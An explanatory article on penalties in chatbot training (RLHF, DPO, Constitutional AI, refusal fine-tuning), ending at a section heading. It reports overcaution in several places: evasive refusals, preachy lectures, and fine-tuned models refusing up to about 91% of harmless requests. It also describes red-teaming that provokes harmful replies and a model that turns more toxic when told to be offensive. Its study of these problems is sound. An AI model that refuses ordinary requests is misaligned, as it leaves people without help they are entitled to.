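# Whether chatbots need to be penalised for harmful or offensive text

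## What it means to punish a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. A chatbot is a large language model that a developer has trained further to answer people usefully. After the earliest part of its training, the model can write insults, slurs and instructions for crimes. Developers suppress such text mainly with preference training, in which people or other models judge which of two or more replies is better and the developer adjusts the chatbot to match. It is an open question whether this adjustment has to include a penalty, a training signal that directly lowers the probability of a given reply, or whether good examples, labels and written principles would be enough without one.

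CSET's *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from a Georgetown University research centre, sorts harmful text into inaccurate information, biased or toxic text, and text that results from malicious use. A method that works on toxic text, such as slurs, need not work on text that serves malicious use, such as a recipe for a nerve agent. A slur makes almost any reply worse, whereas a chemistry explanation may be harmful only when certain people use it.

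### From raw text to a chatbot

The problem starts with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of human writing. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the human text.

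That procedure does not separate good writing from bad. *The Cringe Loss* (2023), a paper from Meta on training with negative examples, points out that standard training treats all of its data as positive examples. An abusive forum post therefore counts as a correct continuation of the abusive thread above it. Developers can delete some of this material beforehand, and CSET lists editing the pretraining data as one of four points of control, along with the two later training stages and filters on prompts and outputs. But deletion can also remove knowledge the model needs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a developer wants the model to be aware of but not to assert in half of its answers. Models need to know about abuse too, since a chatbot trained on data without slurs would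 be a poor forum moderator.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects examples of the replies it wants and continues training the model on them with the same loss, the sum of −log(probability) over the tokens of each example. The model learns to imitate these examples, and the loss includes no bad replies.

Preference training follows. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose origins Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to economics, philosophy and optimal control. People read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, to predict those picks. The usual assumption, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

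P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If A scores one point more than B, people pick A 73% of the time, and with a gap of two points they pick it 88% of the time. Only the gap enters the formula. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt would leave the predicted choices as they were, so comparisons alone cannot tell a developer where zero lies. Developers commonly shift the scores so that they average zero, Rafailov and colleagues note, and under that convention a negative score means no more than "worse than average".

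With the reward model in hand, the developer has the chatbot write replies to a stock of prompts, scores them, and changes the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and Lambert describes what happens when a developer pushes too hard on it: real quality rises with the score for a while, then falls as the score keeps climbing. The usual remedy is a charge for drifting away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training. Write p(y) for the probability that the chatbot gives reply y, and p₀(y) for the probability under the reference model. RLHF then maximises

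average of r(y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from p₀, and β sets the price of moving.

### Punishment and negative reinforcement

People often talk about "negative reinforcement" for chatbots, and they nearly always mean punishment. In psychology, reinforcement makes a behaviour more frequent, while punishment makes it less frequent by attaching a bad consequence to it. Reinforcement is negative when the behaviour removes something unpleasant, as when a driver buckles a seat belt to stop the beeping (Palo Alto University, *reinforcement and punishment*). Heidenreich and Pedersen (2026), in *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare*, attribute much of the confusion to the word "negative", which behaviour analysts use to mean subtraction and other people take to mean harm.

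Machine learning papers also confuse negative reinforcement with punishment. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes giving a model a reward of −1 for each wrong answer to a maths problem, which makes that answer less likely. A psychologist would call this punishment, and most people who propose negative reinforcement against offensive replies also have punishment in mind.

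*Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018), a review of mostly animal research, contrasts punishment with avoidance learning. In avoidance learning, a rat learns a specific action, such as pressing a lever, that prevents a shock. When pressing the lever causes the shock, the rat learns only what not to do, and any other behaviour, from grooming to sitting still, is equally acceptable. The review also reports that suppression of the punished behaviour is more stable when the experimenter rewards an alternative response. A language model's "punishment" is a number that scales a change to its parameters, but the question of what replaces the punished behaviour also arises in the arithmetic of that change.

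### Scores that count only against each other

A developer who wants a chatbot to insult people less has roughly three options. The first is to give insults a low score and train the model with reinforcement learning. The second is to add a term directly to the loss that grows with the probability of the insult, so that training pushes that probability down. The simplest version of this is gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on unwanted text. The third is to train only on good replies, which makes insults rarer only because probabilities sum to one, so making good replies more likely leaves less probability for other replies. The first two options are penalties, but the third is not, because no insult enters the computation.

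Low scores are the least obvious member of that list, because it is tempting to think that a penalty needs a negative number. It does not. Rafailov and colleagues, following earlier work, give the exact solution to the RLHF objective:

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Each reply keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its score. Suppose that a provoked chatbot has only three possible replies, an insult, a refusal and a safe helpful answer, and that β is 1.

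| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Probability at the optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insult | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Refusal | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Safe helpful answer | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The insult's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.18, although its reward is zero and no reward is negative. Subtracting 2 from each reward gives −2, −1 and 0. This multiplies every entry in the fourth column, and Z, by exp(−2), so the final probabilities do not change. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the optimum unchanged.

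For the same reason, the psychologists' distinction makes no difference, at least for RLHF. A developer could deduct two points from every reply, then return one point for a refusal and both points for a safe, helpful answer. This fits the definition of negative reinforcement, but it produces the same chatbot as a scheme of bonuses.

The probabilities depend heavily on the size of the gaps between rewards and on β. Halving β to 0.5 lowers the insult's probability to 0.04 and raises the helpful answer's to 0.80, while doubling β to 2 leaves the three replies nearly level at 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35. No finite score can reduce the insult's probability to zero, because exp never reaches zero. With β at 1 and the other rewards as in the table, the developer would have to score the insult at about −5.4 to reduce its probability to one in a thousand.

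The effect of training also depends on what the scores distinguish. Suppose the reward model only separates harmful replies from harmless ones, giving the insult −2 and the other two replies 0. The probability of the insult falls to 0.12, while the refusal rises to 0.53 and the helpful answer to 0.35, the same three-to-two ratio as before. Because the scores don't measure helpfulness, they cannot make the chatbot more likely to answer than to refuse.

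The formula describes where perfect training would end. Real training moves there in steps, most simply with the policy gradient. After the chatbot has written a reply y, its parameters θ change by

Δθ = α · (r(y) − b) · ∇ log p(y).

Here ∇ log p(y) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely, α is the step size, and b is the baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. The update makes the reply more likely when r(y) − b is positive and less likely when it is negative.

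A natural baseline is the average reward, which for the three replies is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. The insult then has a weight of −0.7, the refusal +0.3 and the helpful answer +1.3, so each time the chatbot writes an insult, the update makes insults less likely. With a baseline of zero, the insult has a weight of 0, and writing one changes nothing. Refusals and helpful answers have weights of +1 and +2, and insults become less likely only because the other replies become more likely.

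These are the same update on average, though one looks like training with a penalty and the other like training without one. Lambert explains that the average of ∇ log p(y) over the chatbot's own replies is zero, because it equals the gradient of the total probability, which is always one. Multiplying that average by any baseline therefore adds nothing. In the example, the average push on the insult's logit is −0.35 with either baseline. A good baseline reduces the noise from one batch to the next, which matters in practice, but it does not change the average update's direction. It therefore makes sense to count a low score as a penalty whatever its sign.

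Many current algorithms estimate the baseline from a handful of replies to the same prompt. In the leave-one-out version, each reply's baseline is the average score of the others. Suppose the chatbot writes two insults, a refusal and a helpful answer, with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2. Each insult gets a weight of −1, the refusal +1/3 and the helpful answer +5/3. If it writes four insults instead, all the weights are zero, so the rewards don't change the chatbot. In a batch of two refusals and two helpful answers, each refusal gets −2/3. Training can therefore make the same refusal, with the same score, more likely or less likely depending on the other replies in the batch.

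### One step up and one step down

Training on scores raises some replies and lowers others at the same time, which hides how different the two effects are. Suppose the three replies are again the only outputs of a single softmax, and one training step either raises the helpful answer or lowers the insult. Raising a reply by a step of size 1 adds 1 − p to its logit, where p is its probability, and subtracts from each other logit the probability of the reply it belongs to. Lowering a reply reverses the signs, so its logit falls by 1 − p and each other logit rises by the probability its own reply already had.

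| Reply | Before | After raising the helpful answer | After lowering the insult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insult | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Safe helpful answer | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

(Rounding makes the last column sum to 1.01.) Both steps lower the insult's probability by nearly the same amount, but raising the probability of the helpful answer also teaches the chatbot what to say instead. The penalty only discourages the insult, and about two thirds of the probability it frees goes to the refusal, only because refusals were already the more likely alternative.

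Penalising a reply that is already rare can also make unpenalised replies less likely. Suppose a chatbot refuses with probability 0.7, answers helpfully with probability 0.2 and insults the user with probability 0.1. One training step against the insult lowers its probability to 0.02, but it also lowers the helpful answer's to 0.14 and raises the refusal's to 0.83. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for simple classifiers that a penalty always raises the probability of the most likely remaining output, and they find that the effect is strongest when the penalised output was already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) restates the result and notes how widespread such penalties, known as negative gradients, are in fine-tuning. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole replies.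 Ren and Sutherland caution that the effect can be more complicated in real preference training, which combines upward and downward pushes on probability over many tokens.

A penalty also has little effect on a response that the chatbot is almost certain to give. If the chatbot insults people with probability 0.99, one step takes only 0.01 off the insult's logit, whereas rewarding a good reply that has probability 0.01 adds 0.99 to that reply's logit. Zhu and colleagues count the small step as an advantage because it protects the ordinary grammar and vocabulary that wrong answers share with right ones, but it would be a disadvantage in training a chatbot that is reliably rude.

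Experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, show how well penalties alone can work under the right conditions. Researchers trained the model on 7,500 problems, using only rewards for correct answers in one run and only penalties for wrong answers in another. Before this training, the model got 63.2% of problems right at the first attempt on a standard maths test. Rewards raised this to 74.1%, and penalties raised it to 75.7%. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained with penalties solved 96.9% of problems at least once, as many as before training, while the model trained with rewards solved 91.2%.

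Here the rewards narrowed the model's range and the penalties preserved it, which seems to contradict the squeezing effect. I think the two results are compatible, because the effect of a penalty depends on which replies the training penalises.

Zhu and colleagues penalised answers that the model had just written, which mostly had a high probability already, and their version of the loss gives an unlikely token only a small push. Ren and Sutherland's warning concerns replies that come from elsewhere and that the model would seldom write. The maths model also had correct solutions among its plausible outputs, and these could gain the probability that the penalised answers lost. For the same to happen in a chatbot, a decent reply would need to be nearly as probable as the insult.

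Training on good replies alone has its own weakness, because making one reply more likely in a real network also makes similar replies more likely, as Ren and Sutherland show. This doesn't happen in the three-reply example because each reply has a separate logit. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that training on correct answers to multiple-choice questions did not significantly lower the likelihood of plausible wrong ones, but that training on wrong answers as negative examples did. The finding may matter little for rudeness, since an insult doesn't closely resemble a courteous reply. Dangerous instructions in a courteous tone are more like the plausible wrong answers, because they resemble good replies.

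### A loss with a penalty built in

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, puts an upward and a downward push into every training example. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The trick is to read the formula for the optimum backwards. If p(y) is proportional to p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), then r(y) must equal β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every reply to the prompt. Human choices depend only on differences between scores, so the constant cancels, and the chatbot's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ the loss is

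L = −log σ( β log[p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − β log[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)] ).

The second term inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the penalty. It is easier to see in the update that follows from the loss:

Δθ ∝ β · w · [∇ log p(y⁺) − ∇ log p(y⁻)].

The first gradient makes the preferred reply more likely, and the second makes the rejected reply less likely, even when the rejected reply is harmless and good but duller than the other. The weight w is σ applied to the difference between the two replies' implied scores, rejected minus preferred. It starts at one half and shrinks as the chatbot learns to score the preferred reply above the rejected one, which makes the updates smaller. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

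With β and the step size at 1, one such step on the pair "helpful answer over insult" moves the chatbot's probability of the insult from 0.5 to 0.33, the refusal from 0.3 to 0.32 and the helpful answer from 0.2 to 0.35. The refusal hardly moves because the upward and downward pushes on its logit cancel. The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so in real networks the preferred reply can itself become less likely during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) describe this effect, called likelihood displacement, in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

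DPO is still popular because it is simple, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct among the models that used it or a variant. In the comparisons Lambert reviews, DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning. One suspected reason is that the replies used for training usually come from other models or from earlier versions of the same model, which is also when squeezing is worst.

### Measuring the result

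Evaluators of such training mostly report three numbers. The harmful-response rate is the share of test prompts for which a person or another model judges the reply harmful. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. It should be high on unsafe requests, such as those in SORRY-Bench, which Razin and colleagues use. The third number, over-refusal, is the refusal rate on harmless requests, and it should be low.

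Lambert illustrates over-refusal with an early chatbot that is asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. The chatbot refuses, saying it would be unethical to harm processes "or any other living being". Lambert attributes such failures to the data and the balance that developers chose, and partly to the instructions the chatbot was given at deployment, more than to RLHF as a method. These failures have become less prominent since 2023.

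A chatbot can have a low harmful-response rate without being useful. After one step of training, the chatbot that had learned to give the helpful answer insulted people 31% of the time, and the one that had only learned not to insult them did so 32% of the time. A test of harmfulness would rate the two about equal, although one answers helpfully nearly twice as often as the other. A model that returns an empty reply to every prompt has a harmful-response rate of zero, and a model so damaged by training that it repeats one phrase forever may too. Some judges would not count either behaviour as a refusal, so only a test on ordinary, harmless requests would show that the chatbot no longer works.

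## InstructGPT, Anthropic's first assistant and Constitutional AI

In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default on its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its language models. These models had gone through SFT and then RLHF, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presents them as the first use of the company's alignment research in a product. Anthropic described its own RLHF assistant in April and Constitutional AI, a variation on RLHF, in December. None of these systems included a separate punishment for harmful text. Harmful replies became rarer only if they scored below the alternatives, so the results depended on who compared the replies and what they looked for.

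### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters in its largest version. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and SFT on these answers produced a first chatbot. The contractors then ranked four to nine replies from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. The reward model learned from every pair of replies in each ranking (6 pairs for four replies, 36 for nine). The last step was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a version of the policy gradient that limits how far one update can move the model.

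PPO takes its baseline from another model, which predicts a reply's score. Replies that score below the prediction become less likely, which is the system's only penalty on harmful text. Ouyang and colleagues also shifted the rewards to make the contractors' own answers average zero, so a negative reward meant that a reply was worse than a typical human answer.

During training, Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors who compared replies to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and reversed that order only for the final evaluation. If a customer asked for something offensive, the contractors could prefer an offensive reply to a polite one, and training would then make the polite reply less likely.

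A toxicity test shows the consequences. The researchers took 5,000 sentence openings from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts, one of which concerns a hazing that got a team suspended, and had each model complete them. Perspective, an automatic rating tool, scored the toxicity of each completion between 0 and 1. The models did the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language". These are the average scores of the largest models:

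| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. Its toxicity score was 16% lower than GPT-3's when told to be respectful and 40% higher when told to be offensive. A smaller InstructGPT, with 6 billion parameters, scored 0.512 when told to be offensive, almost twice GPT-3's score. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive.

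The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which had only imitated the contractors' answers, was slightly less toxic than GPT-3 under all three instructions. Only models also trained with reinforcement learning showed the jump in toxicity under the offensive instruction. Human raters agreed that the SFT model was the least toxic, but they also liked its completions least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it may have produced very short or degenerate text. On customers' real prompts, OpenAI found no significant change in how often the models wrote sexual or violent content, denigrated protected groups or encouraged abuse, all of which were already rare in GPT-3's replies.

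Reinforcement learning weakened other skills. On SQuADv2, a reading test scored out of 100, GPT-3 got 64.3 without worked examples, and the model trained with plain PPO got 43.7. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning raised the score to 59.9. On DROP, a test of reasoning about numbers in a passage, plain PPO lowered the score from 27.5 to 13.1, and the same remedy raised it only to 15.2. In experiments with a small model, a penalty 100 times the usual size for drifting from the reference model did not repair the damage either.

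Ouyang and colleagues did not yet train InstructGPT to refuse instructions, partly because whether a text does harm depends on its use. Toxic text, for example, can help to train a toxicity detector. They also worried that a model trained to refuse some instructions would start to refuse innocuous ones. OpenAI acknowledged that a more obedient model might be easier to misuse, and called reliable refusal an open research problem. In the meantime it relied on content filters, reviews of customers' applications and monitoring.

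### A helpful and harmless assistant

Anthropic did train for refusals. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons, mostly with models of 52 billion parameters. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke harmful replies, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful of the two. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

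A single reward model was trained on both datasets, with the replies that red-teamers picked treated as the losing ones. It therefore gives low scores to replies that red-teamers would pick, and those low scores are the penalty.

The two sets conflict. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness set does much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply in a red-teaming pair, because the reply that complies with a harmful request, such as one for help with a bank robbery, is usually the more helpful. A reward model trained only on red-teaming fails in the same way on helpfulness. Reward models trained on a mixture learned to do both, and large ones did so better. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times its usual weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that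 large models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, which would let them apply a different standard to each.

Bai and colleagues used the reward model's score directly as the reward, so the size of a penalty depended on how reliably people preferred one reply to another. If 95% of people reject a curt answer in favour of a fuller one, the curt answer scores 2.9 points lower. A poison recipe that 95% of people reject in favour of a refusal also scores 2.9 points lower, though it is far worse. The researchers saw "no good reason" to use the raw score except that earlier work had done so, and they suggest that stronger penalties for bad behaviour might improve the model's worst replies.

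They also set β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, to only 0.001, and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, scoring one point higher would then multiply a reply's odds by exp(1000), so every reply except the highest-scoring one would practically disappear. Real training stops well before that optimum, so the length of training had more influence than β on how rare harmful replies became.

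### Evasive answers

Many early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive. Some recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough.

They attribute this to refusal being the easiest way to score well on a red-teaming prompt. The chatbot only has to recognise that a request is harmful and give the same refusal every time. A separate experiment suggests that harmful requests are easy to recognise. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity on ordinary requests for help and measured how far its activity on a new prompt lay from that pattern. Without any harmful examples, the best version of this method placed a random red-teaming prompt farther from the pattern than a random ordinary prompt about 85%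 of the time. Ten harmful examples raised this to 94%.

A better reply to a harmful request would explain what is wrong with the request and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues called this "hostage negotiation", and their data contained few examples. The red-teaming crowdworkers picked the worse of two replies and the conversation continued from it, so from the second turn on, the assistant had usually misbehaved already. Both replies might be poor, and the crowdworkers seldom saw an excellent one.

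The assistant learned mainly what not to do, like a rat that gets shocks for pressing a lever. It could avoid penalties by refusing, much as the rat avoids shocks by sitting still. Refusals also earned the best scores, so the harmlessness comparisons favoured refusing over answering.

Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They could tune the balance to produce either a model that avoided every sensitive topic or one that almost always engaged. For future work, they recommended that crowdworkers pick the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst. They had tried something similar early on, but some crowdworkers found it confusing to provoke harmful replies while choosing the least harmful one.

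### Learning from revised answers

In *Constitutional AI*, published in December, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the evasiveness and the need for human judgements of harm. In their method, language models judge harm using a short list of written principles, called a constitution, while people still judge helpfulness.

The process starts with an assistant trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it complies with most harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The assistant then gets a stock instruction to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. After a further instruction to rewrite the reply, it advises against hacking for those reasons.

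The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 red-teaming prompts. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these, and a language model wrote the rest. Each round used a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little. The critiques were often inaccurate. In the last critique of an answer about shoplifting, for example, the model objected that a frank discussion of illegality might be too intense for young children. Large models did nearly as well when they revised their answers without a critique. Reward models rated each round of revisions as more harmless but less helpful than the one before.

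The researchers then used SFT to train a pretrained model, not yet an assistant, on the revised answers and on ordinary helpful answers from the original assistant. The harmful first drafts do not enter the loss, so this stage does not penalise them. But the good examples still depend partly on preference training, because the assistant that wrote them had learned to follow instructions through RLHF.

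### Comparisons by a language model

In the second stage, the SFT model writes two replies to each red-teaming prompt, and another language model, the feedback model, compares them by answering a multiple-choice question. The question includes the conversation, both replies and one of 16 further principles. Some principles are prohibitions, such as an instruction not to choose toxic, racist or sexist replies. Others describe a good reply, for instance as one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

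The feedback model assigns a probability to each of the two options, and these probabilities become the labels. Bai and colleagues mixed 182,831 such comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and then ran reinforcement learning as before. This approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Like RLHF, it penalises harmful replies by giving them low scores.

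The labels also set the strength of the penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% preference means a gap of 4.6 points between the two scores, and a 60% preference means a gap of 0.4. At the RLHF optimum with β = 1, a 99% preference cuts the losing reply's odds against the winner by a factor of 99, and a 60% preference cuts them by a factor of 1.5.

This mattered when the feedback model reasoned in writing before it answered. Its reasoning usually ended by naming one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and chatbots trained on such labels gave more extreme replies. Bai and colleagues got slightly better results when they made the penalty on each losing reply milder by confining the probabilities to between 20% and 80%, and better results again with limits of 40% and 60%.

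The order of the two stages also matters. Bai and colleagues used SFT mainly to change which replies the model was likely to give, so that reinforcement learning would need less trial and error. The three-reply chatbot shows why this helps. A two-point penalty on insults alone made refusal its most likely reply. If SFT first shifts the starting probabilities to 0.3 for the insult, 0.1 for the refusal and 0.6 for the safe, helpful answer, the same penalty leaves the insult at 0.05, the refusal at 0.14 and the helpful answer at 0.81. The penalty does not distinguish between refusing and answering, so the good examples have to favour answering before it is applied.

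### Good examples with and without comparisons

Because the researchers tested the model after each stage, their results compare good examples alone with good examples followed by comparisons. Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose between their replies, in 10,274 comparisons of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness. The researchers converted the choices to Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Their plots of these scores put the models in the following order:

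| Model | Training against harmful replies | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF for helpfulness only | None | Lowest of the four | Higher than RLHF for both goals |
| First stage of Constitutional AI | SFT on revised answers | Third | Lower than both RLHF models |
| RLHF for both goals | Human comparisons | Second | Lower than RLHF for helpfulness only |
| Both stages of Constitutional AI | Revised answers, then AI comparisons | Highest | No great loss from the second stage |

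Training on good examples alone made the model less harmful than an assistant trained only to be helpful, and training on the comparisons made it less harmful still. This supports adding preference training, but it does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Reinforcement learning also gave the model much more practice, including on nearly a million extra prompts, and it raised the probability of good replies as well as lowering that of bad ones. A fairer test of the penalty would be to train a copy of the SFT model to imitate only the replies that won the comparisons.

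The lead over RLHF with human comparisons is also less clear than the ranking suggests. Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were equally harmless. Crowdworkers in the earlier project had rewarded evasive replies, so the new instruction put the model trained on their comparisons at a disadvantage. That model's harmlessness score fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive.

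The two methods look closer on another measure. The researchers trained a model to predict how harmful a conversation is on a scale from 0 to 4, then used it to score 256 replies to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. The assistant trained only for helpfulness grew more harmful during reinforcement learning. The assistants that learned from human or AI comparisons of harm both grew steadily less harmful, though Bai and colleagues warn that people differ in how they use such a scale.

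The sample replies show the difference in style. Asked about the best career path for a woman, the assistant trained on human comparisons said it was unable to respond. The Constitutional AI assistant recommended any career she was passionate about and named several fields. Bai and colleagues found that this assistant was "virtually never evasive".

The Constitutional AI model could be preachy. When a user asked whether Asians can be trusted, it lectured them on stereotypes and suggested therapy at the end. When the researchers trained it for too long, it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-teaming prompts. They rewrote some of the principles so that the feedback model would, in effect, penalise preachy and accusatory replies, and this seemed to help.

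Anthropic still has a written constitution for its Claude models in 2026, and has experimented with teaching them the reasons behind it. OpenAI worked on evasive refusals again with GPT-5, which it trained to give "safe completions", replies that help as much as safety allows.

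## Training on good examples alone

A developer who wants to avoid penalties can stop after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The first stage of Constitutional AI used SFT on revised answers. Developers can also use simpler examples, pairing harmful requests with polite refusals. They usually add ordinary questions with helpful answers, then train the model to imitate all of the responses. No harmful reply enters the loss, so this training involves no penalty.

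### A few hundred refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how many refusals a model needs. They trained several copies of the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta, each on 20,000 general instructions with helpful answers. One copy got no safety examples, and the others got between 100 and 2,000. These examples paired harmful requests from Anthropic's red-teaming data with safe replies written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chatbot. Most of the replies were refusals.

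When the model was trained without safety examples, the researchers judged 44 of its replies to 50 malicious instructions unsafe. Automatic ratings of harm began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, or 2% to 5% of the training data, reduced harm substantially. General ability hardly changed. On a reading test with yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

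Over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues tested for it with 50 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples replied too cautiously to more than half of them. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few such prompts.

What the model learned also depended on how the safety examples were worded. Training on refusals of questions ("How do I break into a house?") protected it less well against harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than training on refusals of instructions did. Even the model trained without safety examples usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would write an argument for the same claim if told to.

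A model that only imitates will also copy the faults of its examples. The chatbot MPT-7b-chat learned partly from replies in Anthropic's preference data, many of which were evasive. It often responded to malicious instructions by saying it did not understand the question. Its responses to these instructions scored 1.65 on a harm scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.22 for LLaMA trained with 500 safety examples.

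The experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse without any penalty in its own training. But GPT-3.5, which wrote the refusals, had gone through RLHF, so penalties may still be necessary.

### When refusals spread

The 20,000 ordinary examples mattered a great deal. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, left such examples out of a baseline they compared with their own method. They used six chatbots from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. For each of five categories of harm, they trained a separate copy of each chatbot on about 700 harmful requests from that category, all followed by refusals.

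The 30 copies refused 93% to 100% of new harmful requests in their category, but they also refused 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless requests. The harmless requests were general instructions, not questions worded to sound harmful, such as ones about shooting photos. For a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, the results varied by category. Before training, this model refused 0.4% of the harmless requests.

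| Category | Harmful requests refused before training | Harmful requests refused after training | Harmless requests refused after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 64.6% | 99.6% | 18.6% |
| Crime | 34.8% | 99.8% | 57.0% |
| Sexual content | 8.0% | 99.6% | 68.6% |
| Health advice | 4.6% | 99.4% | 83.4% |
| Legal advice | 1.0% | 99.2% | 90.8% |

The less often the model had refused requests in a category before training, the more its refusals spread to harmless requests. Plausibly, the model could already recognise hate speech as something to refuse, so a small change was enough, but it had not learned to do this with legal questions. Since every training example ended in a refusal, a model that refuses everything fits the data perfectly, and minimising the loss does not require it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

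Kasliwal and colleagues also tested something closer to a penalty. They trained one copy of the model on refusals and another on replies that begin by complying. They subtracted the second copy's parameters from the first's, multiplied the difference by a chosen strength, and added the result to the original model's parameters. The subtraction pushes the model away from complying.

When trained at a moderate strength, the Gemma model refused only 7.8% of harmless requests, far fewer than with SFT, but it also refused fewer harmful ones (96.0% of crime requests). At a strength that raised refusals of crime requests to 99.2%, it refused 42.0% of harmless requests. For health advice, it refused 99.0% of harmful requests and 89.2% of harmless ones, slightly worse than SFT. Penalising compliance therefore did little to make refusals more selective, and training too hard caused much of the over-refusal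 with either method.

The researchers' own method makes the same kind of subtraction but changes only a small part of the model, which they select by measuring which parts contribute to refusals. The resulting model refused 90.8% of crime requests and 2.8% of harmless ones. For legal advice, it refused only 36.8% of the requests, along with 11.2% of harmless ones.

### Harmless words in harmful prompts

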